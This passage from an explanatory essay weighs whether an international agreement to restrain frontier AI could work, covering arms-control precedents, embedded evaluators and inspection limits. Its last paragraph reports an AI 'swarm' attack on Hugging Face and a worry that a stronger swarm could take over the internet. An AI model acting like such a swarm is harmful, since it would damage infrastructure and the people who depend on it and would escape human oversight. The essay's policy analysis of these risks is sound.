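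### Does the historical record transfer?

People who think a serious agreement is feasible point to past cooperation between rivals. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks that led to deep and fairly quick cooperation, even between geopolitical enemies. Finke adds that states accepted inspections they might otherwise have resented under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because they believed strongly in the danger. Scher and colleagues think their draft treaty would work technically if governments adopted it now, because frontier AI depends on expensive chips from a narrow supply chain. They concede that the political will does not exist and that better algorithms could make the treaty less effective.

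Skeptics doubt that these comparisons apply. An arms limit saves money, because battleships and missiles are expensive and earn nothing, whereas a limit on AI would reduce companies' revenue and might deprive the public of new medicines. The nuclear powers gave up atmospheric tests but kept testing underground, and nobody has found an equally convenient substitute for the most capable AI models. Many of the treaties that lasted also took years to negotiate, while the leading models now change within months. The Council on Foreign Relations article that describes Anthropic's coding figures praises the company for its warning but says Anthropic understated the extraordinary barriers to controlling the technology.

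Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Two governments could each back evaluators with penalties at home, but neither could send its own supervisors into the other's companies without consent, and consent would depend on the untested methods for hiding secrets from inspectors.

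The skeptics are probably right about a full halt for now, since it would need nearly every condition that is missing. Their argument is much weaker against an incident channel, a ban on narrow uses, or testing before release, because these require less of each side. An agreement on testing would also bring inspectors and companies into regular contact, and it could provide the first trials of some of the monitoring methods.

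A frightening accident could change the payoffs that both governments see. The Hugging Face attack did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Smith argues that China needs to be as frightened as the Americans who are calling for a slowdown. An accident in one country might not frighten the other's government, which could blame it on a careless company, as some people did after the Hugging Face attack.
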